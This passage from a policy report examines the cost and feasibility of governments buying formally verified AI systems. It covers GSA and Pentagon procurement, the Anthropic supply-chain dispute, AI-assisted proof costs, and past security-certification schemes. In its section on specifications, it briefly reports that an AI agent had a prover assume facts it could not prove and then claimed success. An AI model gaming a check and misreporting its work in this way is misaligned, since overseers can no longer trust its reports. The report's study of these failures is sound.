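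The two OMB memoranda do not stop an agency from going further and asking for a proof, as long as it follows the general rules on restrictive requirements. The hospital could ask for a proof covering access to patient records and use the standard clause for the model's answers. Officials may also learn about some models earlier, because a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable ones before release.

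### Whether a guarantee can be checked without the weights

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model, so developers of commercial models guard them closely. M-26-04 advises agencies to avoid demanding weights where practicable. According to Crowell & Moring, GSA's June draft went further and stated that suppliers don't have to disclose weights, proprietary source code or trade secrets.

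Whether a buyer can still check a guarantee depends on what it covers. The hospital can check a proof that a model can't reach patient records without seeing the weights, because the proof concerns only the software around the model. But it does need to know exactly what that software is. Secret source code could be as much of an obstacle here as secret weights are for other guarantees, though a supplier could build the software from published components such as seL4.

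Anyone checking a proof about the network's own behaviour, however, needs the network's weights, as Reluplex did for the collision-avoidance networks. Instead of giving the weights to the hospital, the supplier could show them to an independent laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. The laboratory would check the proof and give the hospital a fingerprint of the network to compare with that of the network on its robots. The hospital would then be trusting the laboratory, which is better than trusting the supplier if the supplier doesn't control the laboratory.

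This might be acceptable for a robot controller, since a small network trained for one job is worth little to a thief. Secrecy would make it harder to arrange for a leading language model, but the bigger obstacle is that the proofs don't exist yet for models of that size.

BEAVER, which bounds the probability that a model's response passes a fixed check, falls between these cases. It needs the model's next-word probabilities, which a supplier could provide through an online interface without handing over the weights. If the interface revealed only the few most likely words, the method could treat the rest as unexplored and still give valid, though wider, bounds. But the hospital would have to trust that the interface ran the same model its nurses would use. The supplier might also refuse, because detailed probabilities can help a competitor imitate a model.

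Open models are the simplest way around the problem until zero-knowledge proofs are practical. The final GSA clause defines a "fully open model" as one whose weights, code and training data are all public, and an "open-weight model" as one whose weights alone are public. Either kind gives an inspector the weights that a verifier needs. GSA relaxes some of its rules on foreign control for fully open models.

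### What the government pays

GSA negotiates government-wide prices with technology firms through its OneGov programme. Until the end of October 2026, agencies could get Anthropic's Claude for $1 per user. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes the deal that replaced that offer.

Agencies now pay for the amount of text the models process, at a 40% discount and with no minimum purchase. OpenAI had switched to usage-based pricing in September. Google was still offering its Gemini models for $0.47 per agency, under a deal due to expire on 15 November.

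Smaller firms offer discounts too. In October GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business, the Maryland firm (US)AI. The firm's discounts on licences and pilot projects run until September 2028, according to *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026).

These prices are a poor guide to what the government would pay for safety. A price of $1 per user looks like a way to win customers, and it can't reflect what either side thinks the product is worth. An agency choosing a more expensive model because of its safety evidence would be a better guide, but that didn't happen in any of these deals.

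Promotional prices can still make a guarantee look expensive. In a made-up example, a supplier charges $100,000 a year for a verified enclosure around the model. For an agency with 10,000 users at $1 each, the enclosure would raise the bill elevenfold, from $10,000 to $110,000. Under the newer pricing, an agency whose usage would cost $1 million at the normal rate pays $600,000, so the same enclosure would add about 17%. An official would find the second increase much easier to justify.

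Wilkinson cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that usage-based pricing makes costs hard to predict. An agency unsure of its basic bill may be reluctant to pay a safety premium on top of it.

### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The Pentagon and Anthropic disputed whether a supplier could limit how the military uses its models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.

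Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes what followed, based on the later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. GSA released its first draft clause, with the similar "any lawful Government purpose" licence, that same day.

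The Pentagon argues that it need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations (Eastman 2026, *Appeals court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*). This concern is reasonable where the military has no ready substitute, because a commander might discover during an operation that the model won't perform a lawful task.

Anthropic argues that the government punished it for refusing a contract term. In a court petition described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company objects that the Pentagon can now exclude any contractor without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. A buyer can ordinarily choose another supplier when it dislikes the terms, but formal exclusion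 also affects the Pentagon's other contractors.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude presented a national security risk covered by the law. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court, and cited a conflicting ruling by a federal court in northern California on a parallel designation. Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

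Anthropic's limits restrict what the customer may do, whereas a safety guarantee restricts what the system can do, and the customer can write the specification for it. For example, the Pentagon could require a proof that a drone stays inside a given area and still not give up any lawful mission.

Proofs of safety can still conflict with a demand for all lawful uses when a supplier builds a permanent limit into its product. Suppose a firm sells a weapons system with a proof that it never fires without a person's approval. If the law allowed autonomous firing, a buyer that insisted on all lawful uses might treat the proven limit as a defect. The firm could make the limit removable, but the proof would then hold only while the limit was switched on. But a proof could also ease one of the Pentagon's worries, since commanders would know in advance which actions the system would not take.

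Other parts of the government have been more accommodating. GSA dropped its "any lawful Government purpose" licence in June, and it announced the new discount deal with Anthropic about a month after the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon. A supplier that insists on firm limits can therefore lose the largest federal technology buyer and still sell to civilian agencies.

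## How large the premium would be

A machine-checked proof about a few thousand lines of software now probably costs a few hundred thousand dollars or less. A comparable proof for seL4, the verified microkernel that withstood DARPA's attackers, cost nearly $3 million. If several buyers split the cost of a proof today, each would pay a small premium. No one has a comparable figure for robots that work among people, because the supplier would also have to model the robots' surroundings. The loss in performance from using a verified system could be larger than the premium, and it varies much more from task to task.

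### What a proof cost before AI

The main proof of the seL4 microkernel, finished in 2009, shows that about 8,700 lines of C code meet a formal specification. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5. Together they cost $362 a line, or about $3.1 million. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives a rounder total of 25 person-years, and Ammann gives 27.

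Nine of the 20.5 person-years went into tools and proof libraries that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of the same kind to take eight person-years including its proof, or $127 a line. Pistachio, an earlier microkernel with no proof, took about six, so by that comparison the proof would add a third to the cost. A standard costing formula gives only four person-years for an ordinary kernel of seL4's size, in which case the proof would double the cost. At $127 a line, the second kernel would still cost less than conventional high-level security evaluation, for which the industry's rule of thumb was $1,000 a line.

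But seL4 is tiny, and its developers designed it with the proof in mind. Gernot Heiser of the seL4 team notes in a 2016 post on the microkerneldude blog, *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, that proof effort grows roughly with the square of a program's size. If that rule held up to 100,000 lines, a proof for a program of that size would have taken about 790 person-years, or $110 million at the seL4 team's labour costs.

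### How far AI has cut the cost

Researchers now test AI on how many of the seL4 theorems it can prove. The best early result was 27%, with GPT-4. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, reached 52% with a model small enough for an agency to run on its own computers, and *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports up to 78%. These percentages show the trend but aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers didn't all use the same theorems.

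A stronger model has since proved everything in a harder collection. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the 4,257 lemmas (smaller results that larger proofs rely on) at the core of Iris, a framework for proving programs correct when several parts run at once. They deleted each human proof but kept the statement, and let the model try up to 30 times with a proof checker reporting errors. It proved 79% of the lemmas on the first attempt and all of them in the end. The run took about 380 hours of model time on a flat-rate subscription. Memorization can't fully explain this result, because the system also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in that proof language.

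The model had one big advantage because experts had already worked out which lemmas to prove. In *SeVerus*, Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026) removed this help in steps, until the AI had only a program and its specification. With a budget of $5 per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol solved the hardest step for 52 of 60 targets. Its failures were concentrated among targets with long chains of lemmas. Those targets contain most of the steps, so it reliably solved only 35% of the steps overall.

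Proofs also cost more when the lemmas they need are not supplied. Silva and colleagues cite a test that supplied the lemmas, where Claude Opus 4.5 had a 93.9% success rate at $13.65 a task. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) did not supply them and reports an average cost of $52 for the same model, which also spent more than $500 on one task and failed.

Whole projects give a better idea of what a supplier would pay. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), Tobias Philipp, who works for a German security firm, describes having AI agents write and verify a collection of security programs. Three of the programs took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. One of the three took about six hours of human time, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for a similar program. That is a 40-fold saving, or about 20-fold after counting review and preparation. This estimate rests on a single comparison.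 Also, for most of the programs, the proofs show only that the program won't fail in certain ways while running, such as by reading outside its memory.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes the closest comparison with seL4, the verification of a teaching operating system called xv6. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of code, which were not written with proof in mind. The verification took 102 days, uncovered 11 bugs, and cost under $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus computer rental.

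The two researchers' time was worth far more than the subscriptions. If both worked on nothing else, they spent about 0.56 person-years. At the seL4 team's labour costs, that time comes to $78,000, and adding the subscriptions brings the total to $12 a line. Two senior computer scientists in 2026 probably cost more, and tripling the rate gives $35 a line. Excluding the kernel, the seL4 proof cost about $330 a line. The cost per line has therefore fallen by a factor of between nine and 27.

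This estimate is rough because the two proofs cover different properties and both teams were experts. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with such ratios. Hickey, also a specialist, directed AI agents from a verified compiler to a chip design in five weeks. Partway through, he calculated a ratio for the cost of verification, then withdrew it the same day because another run had changed it by a factor of 52.

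Keeping proofs up to date has also become faster. A small improvement to seL4 that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed xv6, their agents typically repaired the proofs in 35 minutes, although one change that also altered a specification took 12 hours. This partly addresses the trade associations' complaint about frequent updates. At 35 minutes each, 100 changes a day would take about 58 hours of agent time, which a supplier could split among several agents or reduce by checking changes in batches.

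If the verified enclosure around the hospital's chatbot has 10,000 lines of code, proving it might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, based on the xv6 figures. Ammann's budgets of about £3 million per team are higher, but they cover two to four people for 10 to 15 months to write the software as well as prove it, plus up to £200,000 of computing in each eight-week cycle. A supplier with no competitors could charge a premium well above these costs.

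### Specifications and world models

If proofs cost less, everything else makes up a larger share of the total cost. The formal specification of seL4 took about four months to write, less than 2% of the effort that went into the proof. If the rest of that effort had been one-thirtieth as large, the specification would have made up a third of the total.

Settling the specifications was slow for xv6 as well. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 instructions to their agents, about 160,000 words. When they hadn't understood a problem well enough to state it precisely, the agents kept adding lemmas for days without making progress, and the researchers had to throw the work away and start again.

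Near the end of the project, they also found that one of their theorems, meant to show that files survive a crash, was empty because it assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every restart. An agent had recorded this in a long design note that neither researcher had read to the end. A buyer who accepted that proof would have paid for a guarantee that did not cover files saved before a crash.

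Philipp describes a similar failure in a program for secure remote connections. The agent swapped two inputs in the calculation of an encryption key. Every proof passed because no specification covered their order, and the mistake was discovered only when the program failed to exchange encrypted messages with a standard one. In another case, the agent told the prover to assume facts it couldn't prove, then reported success. So a buyer has to budget for ordinary tests and for someone to read the specification, even when the proof costs almost nothing.

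AI may eventually make specifications cheaper too, but researchers disagree about how close that is. *LiveFMBench* (2026) reports that models and agents still fail to produce correct ones even under favourable conditions. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) warns that a specification can be good enough to verify one program and still permit unwanted behaviour. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes training models to write specifications, and argues that this becomes more important as AI gets better at proofs. *Specula* (2026), however, describes a system that writes and uses specifications without human help, and argues that reliable results are feasible even with unreliable agents.

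World models are harder still. Kaashoek and Zeldovich started from an official formal description of the processor, about 60,000 lines long once translated for their proof checker, and added their own models of memory, the disk and other devices. They ran 77 tests to compare the combined model with other implementations of the same kind of computer, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, their model disk carried out requests in order, while another implementation could reorder them. They had to correct the model and redo some of the proofs.

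No one has written an official formal description of a hospital depot. Ammann's programme lists robots in human environments among the systems it still hopes to be able to model. Checking such a model also takes time that AI can't save. One depot would need 16 months to collect the evidence, but ten similar depots could collect it in about seven weeks, which is another reason for buyers to join together.

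### How much performance the buyer gives up

A quantilizer's shortfall depends on how much better the best actions are than the merely good ones. Suppose first that the trusted source produces actions whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best tenth lie between 0.9 and 1, so a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ averages 0.95. A system that takes the best of a million draws gets almost exactly 1, so a buyer who chooses the quantilizer loses about 5% of the value.

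Now suppose that the values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, in which high values get steadily rarer but have no upper limit. The best tenth begins at $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. In an exponential distribution, the values above any threshold exceed it by 1 on average, so the quantilizer averages

$$1+\ln\frac{1}{q} \approx 3.3 \quad\text{at } q=0.1.$$

The best of $n$ draws averages $1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n}$, or about $\ln n + 0.58$. For a million draws that is 14.4, so the buyer loses 77%.

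The third row of the table uses a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, which has a much heavier upper tail. It describes tasks where a few actions are worth hundreds of times the average.

| Values of the source's actions | Average action | Quantilizer, $q=0.1$ | Best of a million | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 5% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 3.3 | 14.4 | 77% |
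| Pareto, exponent 2, mean 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 886 | 99.6% |

The quantilizer does about equally well in the last two rows, but the loss grows because the maximizer does much better. Where values have a ceiling, searching harder soon stops helping. In the exponential case, every tenfold increase in search adds another 2.3 to the maximizer's average, and the quantilizer gains none of it. A lower $q$ would recover the loss, but matching the maximizer's average of 14.4 would require a $q$ of about 1.5 in a million. The upper bound on the quantilizer's harm would then be about 655,000 times the expected harm of the trusted source.

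Depot routes are probably close to the first row, since no route can be shorter than a straight line. A search for new drugs may be closer to the third row, because one compound in a million can be worth more than all the rest. But the table measures losses only by the objective's own score. If the maximizer's best plan causes harm that the objective doesn't count, the buyer loses less by avoiding that plan than the table suggests, and may even gain overall.

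The comparison with the average action also matters to an agency that now relies on human drivers. Switching to the quantilizer's action would be a large improvement in every row.

Proofs can slow a system down as well. The fastest verified version of seL4's most important operation took 227 processor cycles, 21% more than the 188 cycles of the fastest unverified version. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental reason for the gap, because they could have verified the newer improvements but hadn't yet. They also accepted a delay in the kernel's response to interrupts, which are urgent signals from devices, that was about ten times longer than seemed achievable, because the changes needed to shorten it would have been hard to prove correct. Heiser reports that two file systems written in a language designed for proof matched the speed of ordinary ones but used about twice as much processor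 time.

Newer methods may avoid much of this. Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed almost nothing in xv6 apart from fixing its bugs, so there is little reason to expect the verified version to be slower. The large recent losses, such as the "verifier tax" on software agents, come from systems that block actions at runtime. A buyer should ask whether a guarantee comes from a proof about existing software or from a monitor that blocks actions during use.

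### When the guarantee pays for itself

As an example with invented figures, suppose ten agencies want the same AI system, and each expects it to bring $10 million of benefits a year. Verification costs $20 million, roughly the budget of five of ARIA's teams. Split among the agencies over five years, that is $0.4 million per agency a year. The verified system also performs 5% less well, which costs each agency another $0.5 million a year in lost benefits.

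The guarantee is meant to prevent an accident that would cost an agency $100 million. At a cost of $0.9 million a year, it pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of the accident by at least 0.9 percentage points, for example from 1.5% to 0.6%. In general, the necessary reduction is

$$\Delta p = \frac{V/(NT) + sB}{A},$$

where $V$ is the cost of verification, $N$ the number of buyers, $T$ the number of years, $s$ the shortfall as a fraction, $B$ the annual benefit and $A$ the cost of the accident. The next table varies the number of buyers, and shows what would happen if AI made verification ten times cheaper.

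| Number of agencies | Reduction needed if verification costs $20 million | Reduction needed if it costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 2 | 2.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 0.54 points |
| 50 | 0.58 points | 0.51 points |
| 200 | 0.52 points | 0.50 points |

Cutting the cost of verification tenfold helps a single buyer as much as finding nine others to share it. At $20 million, the shortfall is the larger cost when there are more than eight buyers. Beyond that point, more buyers and cheaper proofs make little difference, and the supplier would do better to improve performance. With the 77% shortfall from the exponential case, even ten buyers would need a reduction of 8.1 points.

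Even a perfect guarantee on these terms can't pay for itself if the ordinary system has only a 0.5% chance of a $100 million accident each year. Preventing small accidents doesn't justify the cost either. At $250,000 an injury, each agency would have to prevent 3.6 injuries a year to break even, but the veterans' hospital expected ordinary robots to injure only 2.5 people in ten years. A guarantee at this price is worth buying only if there is enough risk of a rare disaster or the fleet is much larger than one depot's.

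### If nobody knows the probability

The obvious objection is that no one knows whether a new AI system's yearly chance of disaster is 1.5% or 0.015%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.9%, the ten agencies would need about 333 years of operation without a disaster between them, or 33 years each, and they would have replaced the system long before then. The proof doesn't help much either, because it limits only the verified system's risk, and the saving also depends on the ordinary system's risk.

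The agency doesn't need the exact probability if it can judge whether the reduction is likely to be above or below 0.9 points. It should buy if engineers put the reduction between 2 and 10 points, and shouldn't if they put it below 0.1. But a plausible range of 0.1 to 5 points, which is quite likely for a new technology, wouldn't settle the decision.

In that case, the agency can compare its possible mistakes. Buying the guarantee wastes $0.8 million a year if the true reduction is 0.1 points, while not buying it loses an average of $4.1 million a year if the true reduction is 5 points, so a cautious agency would buy. Some of the theory behind guaranteed-safe AI is meant to support this kind of reasoning. Ammann wants world models to handle Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign a probability, as well as ordinary probabilities. But the answer depends heavily on the top of the range,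 and anyone who wants the purchase to go ahead can suggest a high figure. An agency that used this method would need to get its range from people with nothing to gain from the sale.

Agencies can also estimate the risk from near misses, which are far more common than disasters. If engineers think that one near miss in 100 would end in the $100 million accident, a yearly risk of 0.9% at each agency corresponds to about nine near misses a year across the ten agencies. Thirty in the first year would suggest a risk of about 3% at each agency, which would give the agencies a stronger reason to pay for the guarantee. This method would work for robots that nearly hit people, as long as staff report the incidents. It would work much less well for a disaster that gives no warning, such as a single theft of every patient record.

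## What happened when governments bought to security standards

A guarantee becomes affordable when enough agencies buy it, and the US government has tried several times to create that demand for computer security. Suppliers usually complied when a standard required slightly more than they already offered and private customers wanted the same thing. Few built products for the levels that required mathematical proof, because hardly anyone bought them.

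### The Orange Book

The closest precedent for buying verified-safe AI is the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. The US Defense Department published it in August 1983 and made it a department standard in December 1985.

From about 1970, the US military wanted people with different security clearances to be able to share one computer. At first it planned to fund the research and then order secure computers built to its own specification. In 1972 an Air Force panel estimated that not having them cost $100 million a year. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), Lipner, who took part from the early 1970s, finds it surprising that the panel barely mentioned the commercial computer industry, which had many other customers to please. In the late 1970s the Pentagon decided instead to publish security criteria and let makers of commercial computers submit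 their products to a new evaluation centre at the National Security Agency (NSA).

The Orange Book had six classes above "minimal protection". The counts in the table come from Lipner's yearly figures and include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Class | What it added | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control who reads their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system identifies each user and logs security events | 32 |
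| B1 | The system labels data by classification and enforces rules that users can't override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy, and a search for hidden ways to leak data | 6 |
| B3 | A security core structured so that evaluators can analyse it | 5 |
| A1 | A formal specification of the design, with a proof that it fits the security model | 4 |

The rules that begin at B1 are called mandatory controls. They stop a program that has read a Top Secret file from writing to a file that someone with a lower clearance can open, even if the user running the program wants it to.

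A1 required a proof about the design but not a proof that the finished program followed it, and some specialists in automated proof considered the exercise worthless for that reason. Drafts of the Orange Book had included a class A2, with proofs down to the source code, but the published version left it out because nobody could yet do this for a whole operating system. In the 1980s a highly trained specialist could verify perhaps two to six lines of code a day, and the world had fewer than 200 such people. At four lines a day, one specialist would have needed about ten years for the 10,000-line core of SCOMP, a secure minicomputer from Honeywell that became the first A1 product.

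Of the 76 evaluations, 60 were at C2 or B1 and only four were at A1. The evaluation centre, whose staff called B1 "training wheels" for the higher classes, had expected suppliers to start at C2 and work their way up.

### Why so few suppliers reached A1

Digital Equipment, then one of the largest US computer makers, spent most of the 1980s developing a virtual machine monitor that it intended for A1. The program let one computer run several separate operating systems at different security levels. The company conceived it in 1981, had a prototype running by 1984 and began full trials with customers in late 1989. By then the computer it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer models. The monitor didn't support Ethernet, and many customers had replaced shared computers with individual workstations. Export controls would have made it hard to sell even to NATO allies. Lipner, who managed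 the group, cancelled the product in 1990 because he expected it to lose money.

Honeywell finished its product but sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never recovered its costs. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over a B3 rating. On sales of 30 machines, that would have meant one or two more. A1 differed from B3 almost entirely in the formal specification and the work based on it, so the estimate roughly indicates how much customers valued a proof. Honeywell gave up the formal work and aimed for B3.

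Evaluation was also slow and unpredictable. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls that he and his Orange Book co-authors often disagreed about what their own words meant when evaluators asked. The centre settled these questions through formal interpretations, which took anywhere from weeks to years. Evaluators treated the interpretations like case law. The interpretations tended to add requirements, which suppliers called "criteria creep". Some suppliers abandoned a product because its hardware became obsolete during evaluation.

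Even a supplier that knew the requirements might decline to meet them if doing so would slow its product. A draft had named RACF, IBM's security add-on for mainframes, as an example of C2, but the product received only the lower C1 rating. Schaefer attributes this to IBM's customers, who wanted to be able to turn off the security log to make their systems faster. Lipner remembers that RACF lacked a different feature, one that would have kept data from deleted files out of new ones, and says IBM's engineers thought it would slow the system too much.

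Government buyers didn't help much. Schaefer describes an Air Force office that wanted to require a B2 operating system "or equivalent". Only one product, Multics, had that rating, so the procurement officer rejected the requirement as anticompetitive. Other offices demanded A1 for systems where B1 would have been enough, and at least one asked for A2, which didn't exist. Suppliers also complained that agencies announced strict security requirements and later waived them. Schaefer couldn't persuade the evaluation centre's own director, or most of its office chiefs, to use the products it had rated.

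The government then settled for a lower standard, C2. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The policy worked, though somewhat late. Suppliers completed six evaluations across all classes in 1992 and 17 in 1994. Most large suppliers put their standard operating systems through C2 evaluation, so an agency could hardly buy one without a C2 rating. Lipner considers it an open question whether suppliers would have added the same features anyway.

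His overall verdict is negative, because the government was too small a customer to change how suppliers built their products and it asked for features that few customers valued. Commercial buyers didn't use mandatory controls, and even the military had trouble with them. An experiment at the Naval Research Laboratory found that they made a message system almost unusable.

### The Common Criteria

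European countries had meanwhile set up their own evaluations, so a supplier that wanted to sell on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two. The Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced the competing schemes at the end of the 1990s. It separates what a product does from how much evidence there is that the product does it. It has seven assurance levels for that evidence, from EAL1, which involves basic testing, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. Member countries agreed to accept each other's certificates up to EAL4.

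According to GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), from July 2002 US agencies buying commercial security products for national security systems had to choose evaluated ones. An agency could defer compliance, case by case, if the evaluated products didn't cover its needs or didn't include the latest technology.

Suppliers responded, and the US list grew from about 20 evaluated products in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, with another 142 under evaluation. But evaluation was expensive and slow. In the scheme's early years, laboratories charged $100,000 to $170,000 for an evaluation at EAL2, which took four to six months, and $300,000 to $750,000 for one at EAL4, which took one to two years. A supplier typically needed about six months to prepare the documents before a laboratory could start.

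As a result, agencies often couldn't buy what they wanted. Of 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, ten told GAO that the list didn't have the current versions, and seven said it lacked products they needed. A Cisco executive quoted in FCW's *GAO* (2006) said that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. Staff losses threatened to make this worse. In one year the programme lost about ten of the people who reviewed the laboratories' work, and training a replacement took 12 to 24 months.

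The participating governments eventually gave up on broad evaluation. Lipner reports that some began to question the process as early as 2005, and that they concluded that examining design documents in detail brought no benefit. They moved to narrow lists of security features, with a fixed test for each. In 2014 the US scheme announced that broad evaluation of operating systems, which had been the main purpose of the Orange Book, didn't improve security enough to justify its cost.

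### Whether certified products were more secure

Officials told GAO that evaluations found faults in nearly every product and led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven suppliers GAO visited said that evaluation had improved how they developed software. However, a supplier could also deal with a faulty feature by removing it from the evaluation, in which case the certificate didn't cover it. Nobody had collected figures on faults and fixes, partly because the laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with their customers, so GAO couldn't establish whether the scheme worked.

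People with experience of the process mostly thought it helped a little. *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) quotes a former evaluation engineer named Smith, who had no doubt that such schemes produce more secure products, but thought suppliers were asking whether they were getting "the most bang for the buck". Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and a prominent critic, told Route Fifty (*Under attack*, 2007) that evaluation was beneficial but not cost-effective.

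Later data fit that view. *sec-certs* (2023) matched Common Criteria certificates with public records of vulnerabilities. Products with higher assurance levels had somewhat less severe vulnerabilities, with a correlation of −0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in severity. The study found no such link with the number of vulnerabilities. It compared only certified products, so it doesn't show whether they were safer than uncertified ones. Researchers may also search harder for flaws in products with the highest assurance levels, since these often protect something valuable.

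Even products certified at high levels had serious flaws. *SoK* (2026), a review of how evaluations go wrong, lists three critical vulnerabilities in such products. One of them, ROCA, was a fault in how certain security chips generated encryption keys, which let an attacker calculate a secret key from the public one. A laboratory can confirm that a chip works as documented and still miss a mathematical weakness that nobody thought to check for.

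A machine-checked proof is better evidence than most of what these laboratories examined, because no one has to judge whether a design document is convincing. But like a certificate, it covers only the properties in the specification. Under the Common Criteria, a laboratory evaluates one fixed version of a product. *SoK* adds that this approach is hard to apply to cloud services and products with AI components, because they change constantly.

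### Ada and the cryptography standard

The Pentagon has also tried to improve software by specifying how suppliers write it. In the 1970s its contractors used hundreds of programming languages and dialects, which made military software expensive to maintain. The Pentagon commissioned one new language, Ada, designed to catch many mistakes before a program runs. From the mid-1980s its policy called for Ada in new weapons and command systems, and in 1990 Congress extended the requirement to all the department's software from June 1991.

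The law applied only "where cost effective", and a designated official could grant an exemption. As the commercial market grew, contractors could argue that C or C++ was cheaper because programmers and tools were easy to find. A National Research Council committee advised the Pentagon to keep the requirement for combat software and drop it elsewhere. In April 1997 the Pentagon dropped it altogether. Ada remained in use in fields such as avionics, where some buyers had their own reasons to want it.

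FIPS 140 is the standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and manage keys. NIST published the first version in 1994, and the standard is still in use. It is the precedent Jake Taylor cites for verified purchasing of AI. A laboratory tests each module, for example by feeding it known inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. US agencies may use only validated modules when they protect sensitive data with cryptography. They could once waive this rule, but Congress removed that option in 2002.

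FIPS 140 was easier to sustain than the Orange Book because it covers one component rather than a whole operating system, and most of its requirements have a right answer. Banks and other private customers also need good encryption. A supplier can also build one validated module into many products, which spreads the cost, as 200 depots could share one proof.

Validation applies to a particular version of a module, so a supplier that repairs a security flaw may have to send the module back for review. Until the review is finished, an agency has to choose between the repaired version and the validated one. Contracts for verified-safe AI should spare agencies that choice by stating in advance which version they must run.

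### Certifying contractors instead of products

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's programme for checking how well its contractors protect sensitive information on their own computers. The Pentagon created it because contractors' promises had proved unreliable. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a paper for CSET, describes how the first rules let contractors declare that they complied. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they had not implemented many of the required measures, including some basic ones. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, 70% claimed to comply but only 13% met the minimum.

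The Pentagon's first answer was to have outside auditors inspect nearly all its suppliers before they could even bid. After objections about the burden, and about private auditors deciding who could compete, it cut the number of suppliers needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. Schoemaker gives the Pentagon's estimates for the revised plan:

- The programme as a whole would cost about $4 billion a year, plus $10 million for the department itself.
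- A self-assessment would cost a company about $14,300 a year, and an outside certification about $37,000.
- Requiring certification from most of the roughly 80,000 companies that handle the more sensitive information would add $1.8 billion a year.

These figures exclude what companies spend on the security measures. The extra $22,700 per company is the cost of not taking companies at their word, and it improves security only if the audit finds something or the prospect of an audit makes the company behave better. Given the gap between 70% and 13%, audits probably often do one or the other.

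The Pentagon announced the programme in 2019 but only started putting the requirement into new contracts on 10 November 2025, mostly as self-assessments. The rule scheduled a second phase for 10 November 2026, in which contracts involving the more sensitive information generally require outside certification. Full application is due in November 2028. Outside certification was supposed to make the programme credible, but the Pentagon is only starting to use it in late 2026, so it is too early to tell whether there are enough auditors.

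### A deadline in progress

The US government has set a purchasing deadline for the switch to post-quantum cryptography. A large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, and an adversary can record encrypted messages now to read later. NIST published the first three standards designed to resist such attacks in August 2024. NSA requires new purchases for national security systems to support the new algorithms from 1 January 2027, unless it has made an exception. By the end of 2030, agencies are supposed to phase out equipment that can't be upgraded.

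This deadline has advantages that the Orange Book lacked. The standards define the algorithms exactly, and NIST already has laboratories that can test products against them. Private companies also moved early, without waiting for government purchases. Google turned on post-quantum key exchange in Chrome in 2024, and Apple added it to iMessage the same year. The performance shortfall is small for most users. To agree on a key, the best-known new method sends about a kilobyte in each direction, compared with 32 bytes for a common older method, a difference that matters for a tiny sensor but not for a laptop.

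The deadline could still slip. Suppliers need FIPS 140 validation for their new modules, so a backlog at the laboratories or NIST would leave agencies asking for exceptions. Old equipment is a bigger problem, because a radio or satellite may have its encryption built into the hardware and stay in service for decades.

### The lessons CSET draws for AI

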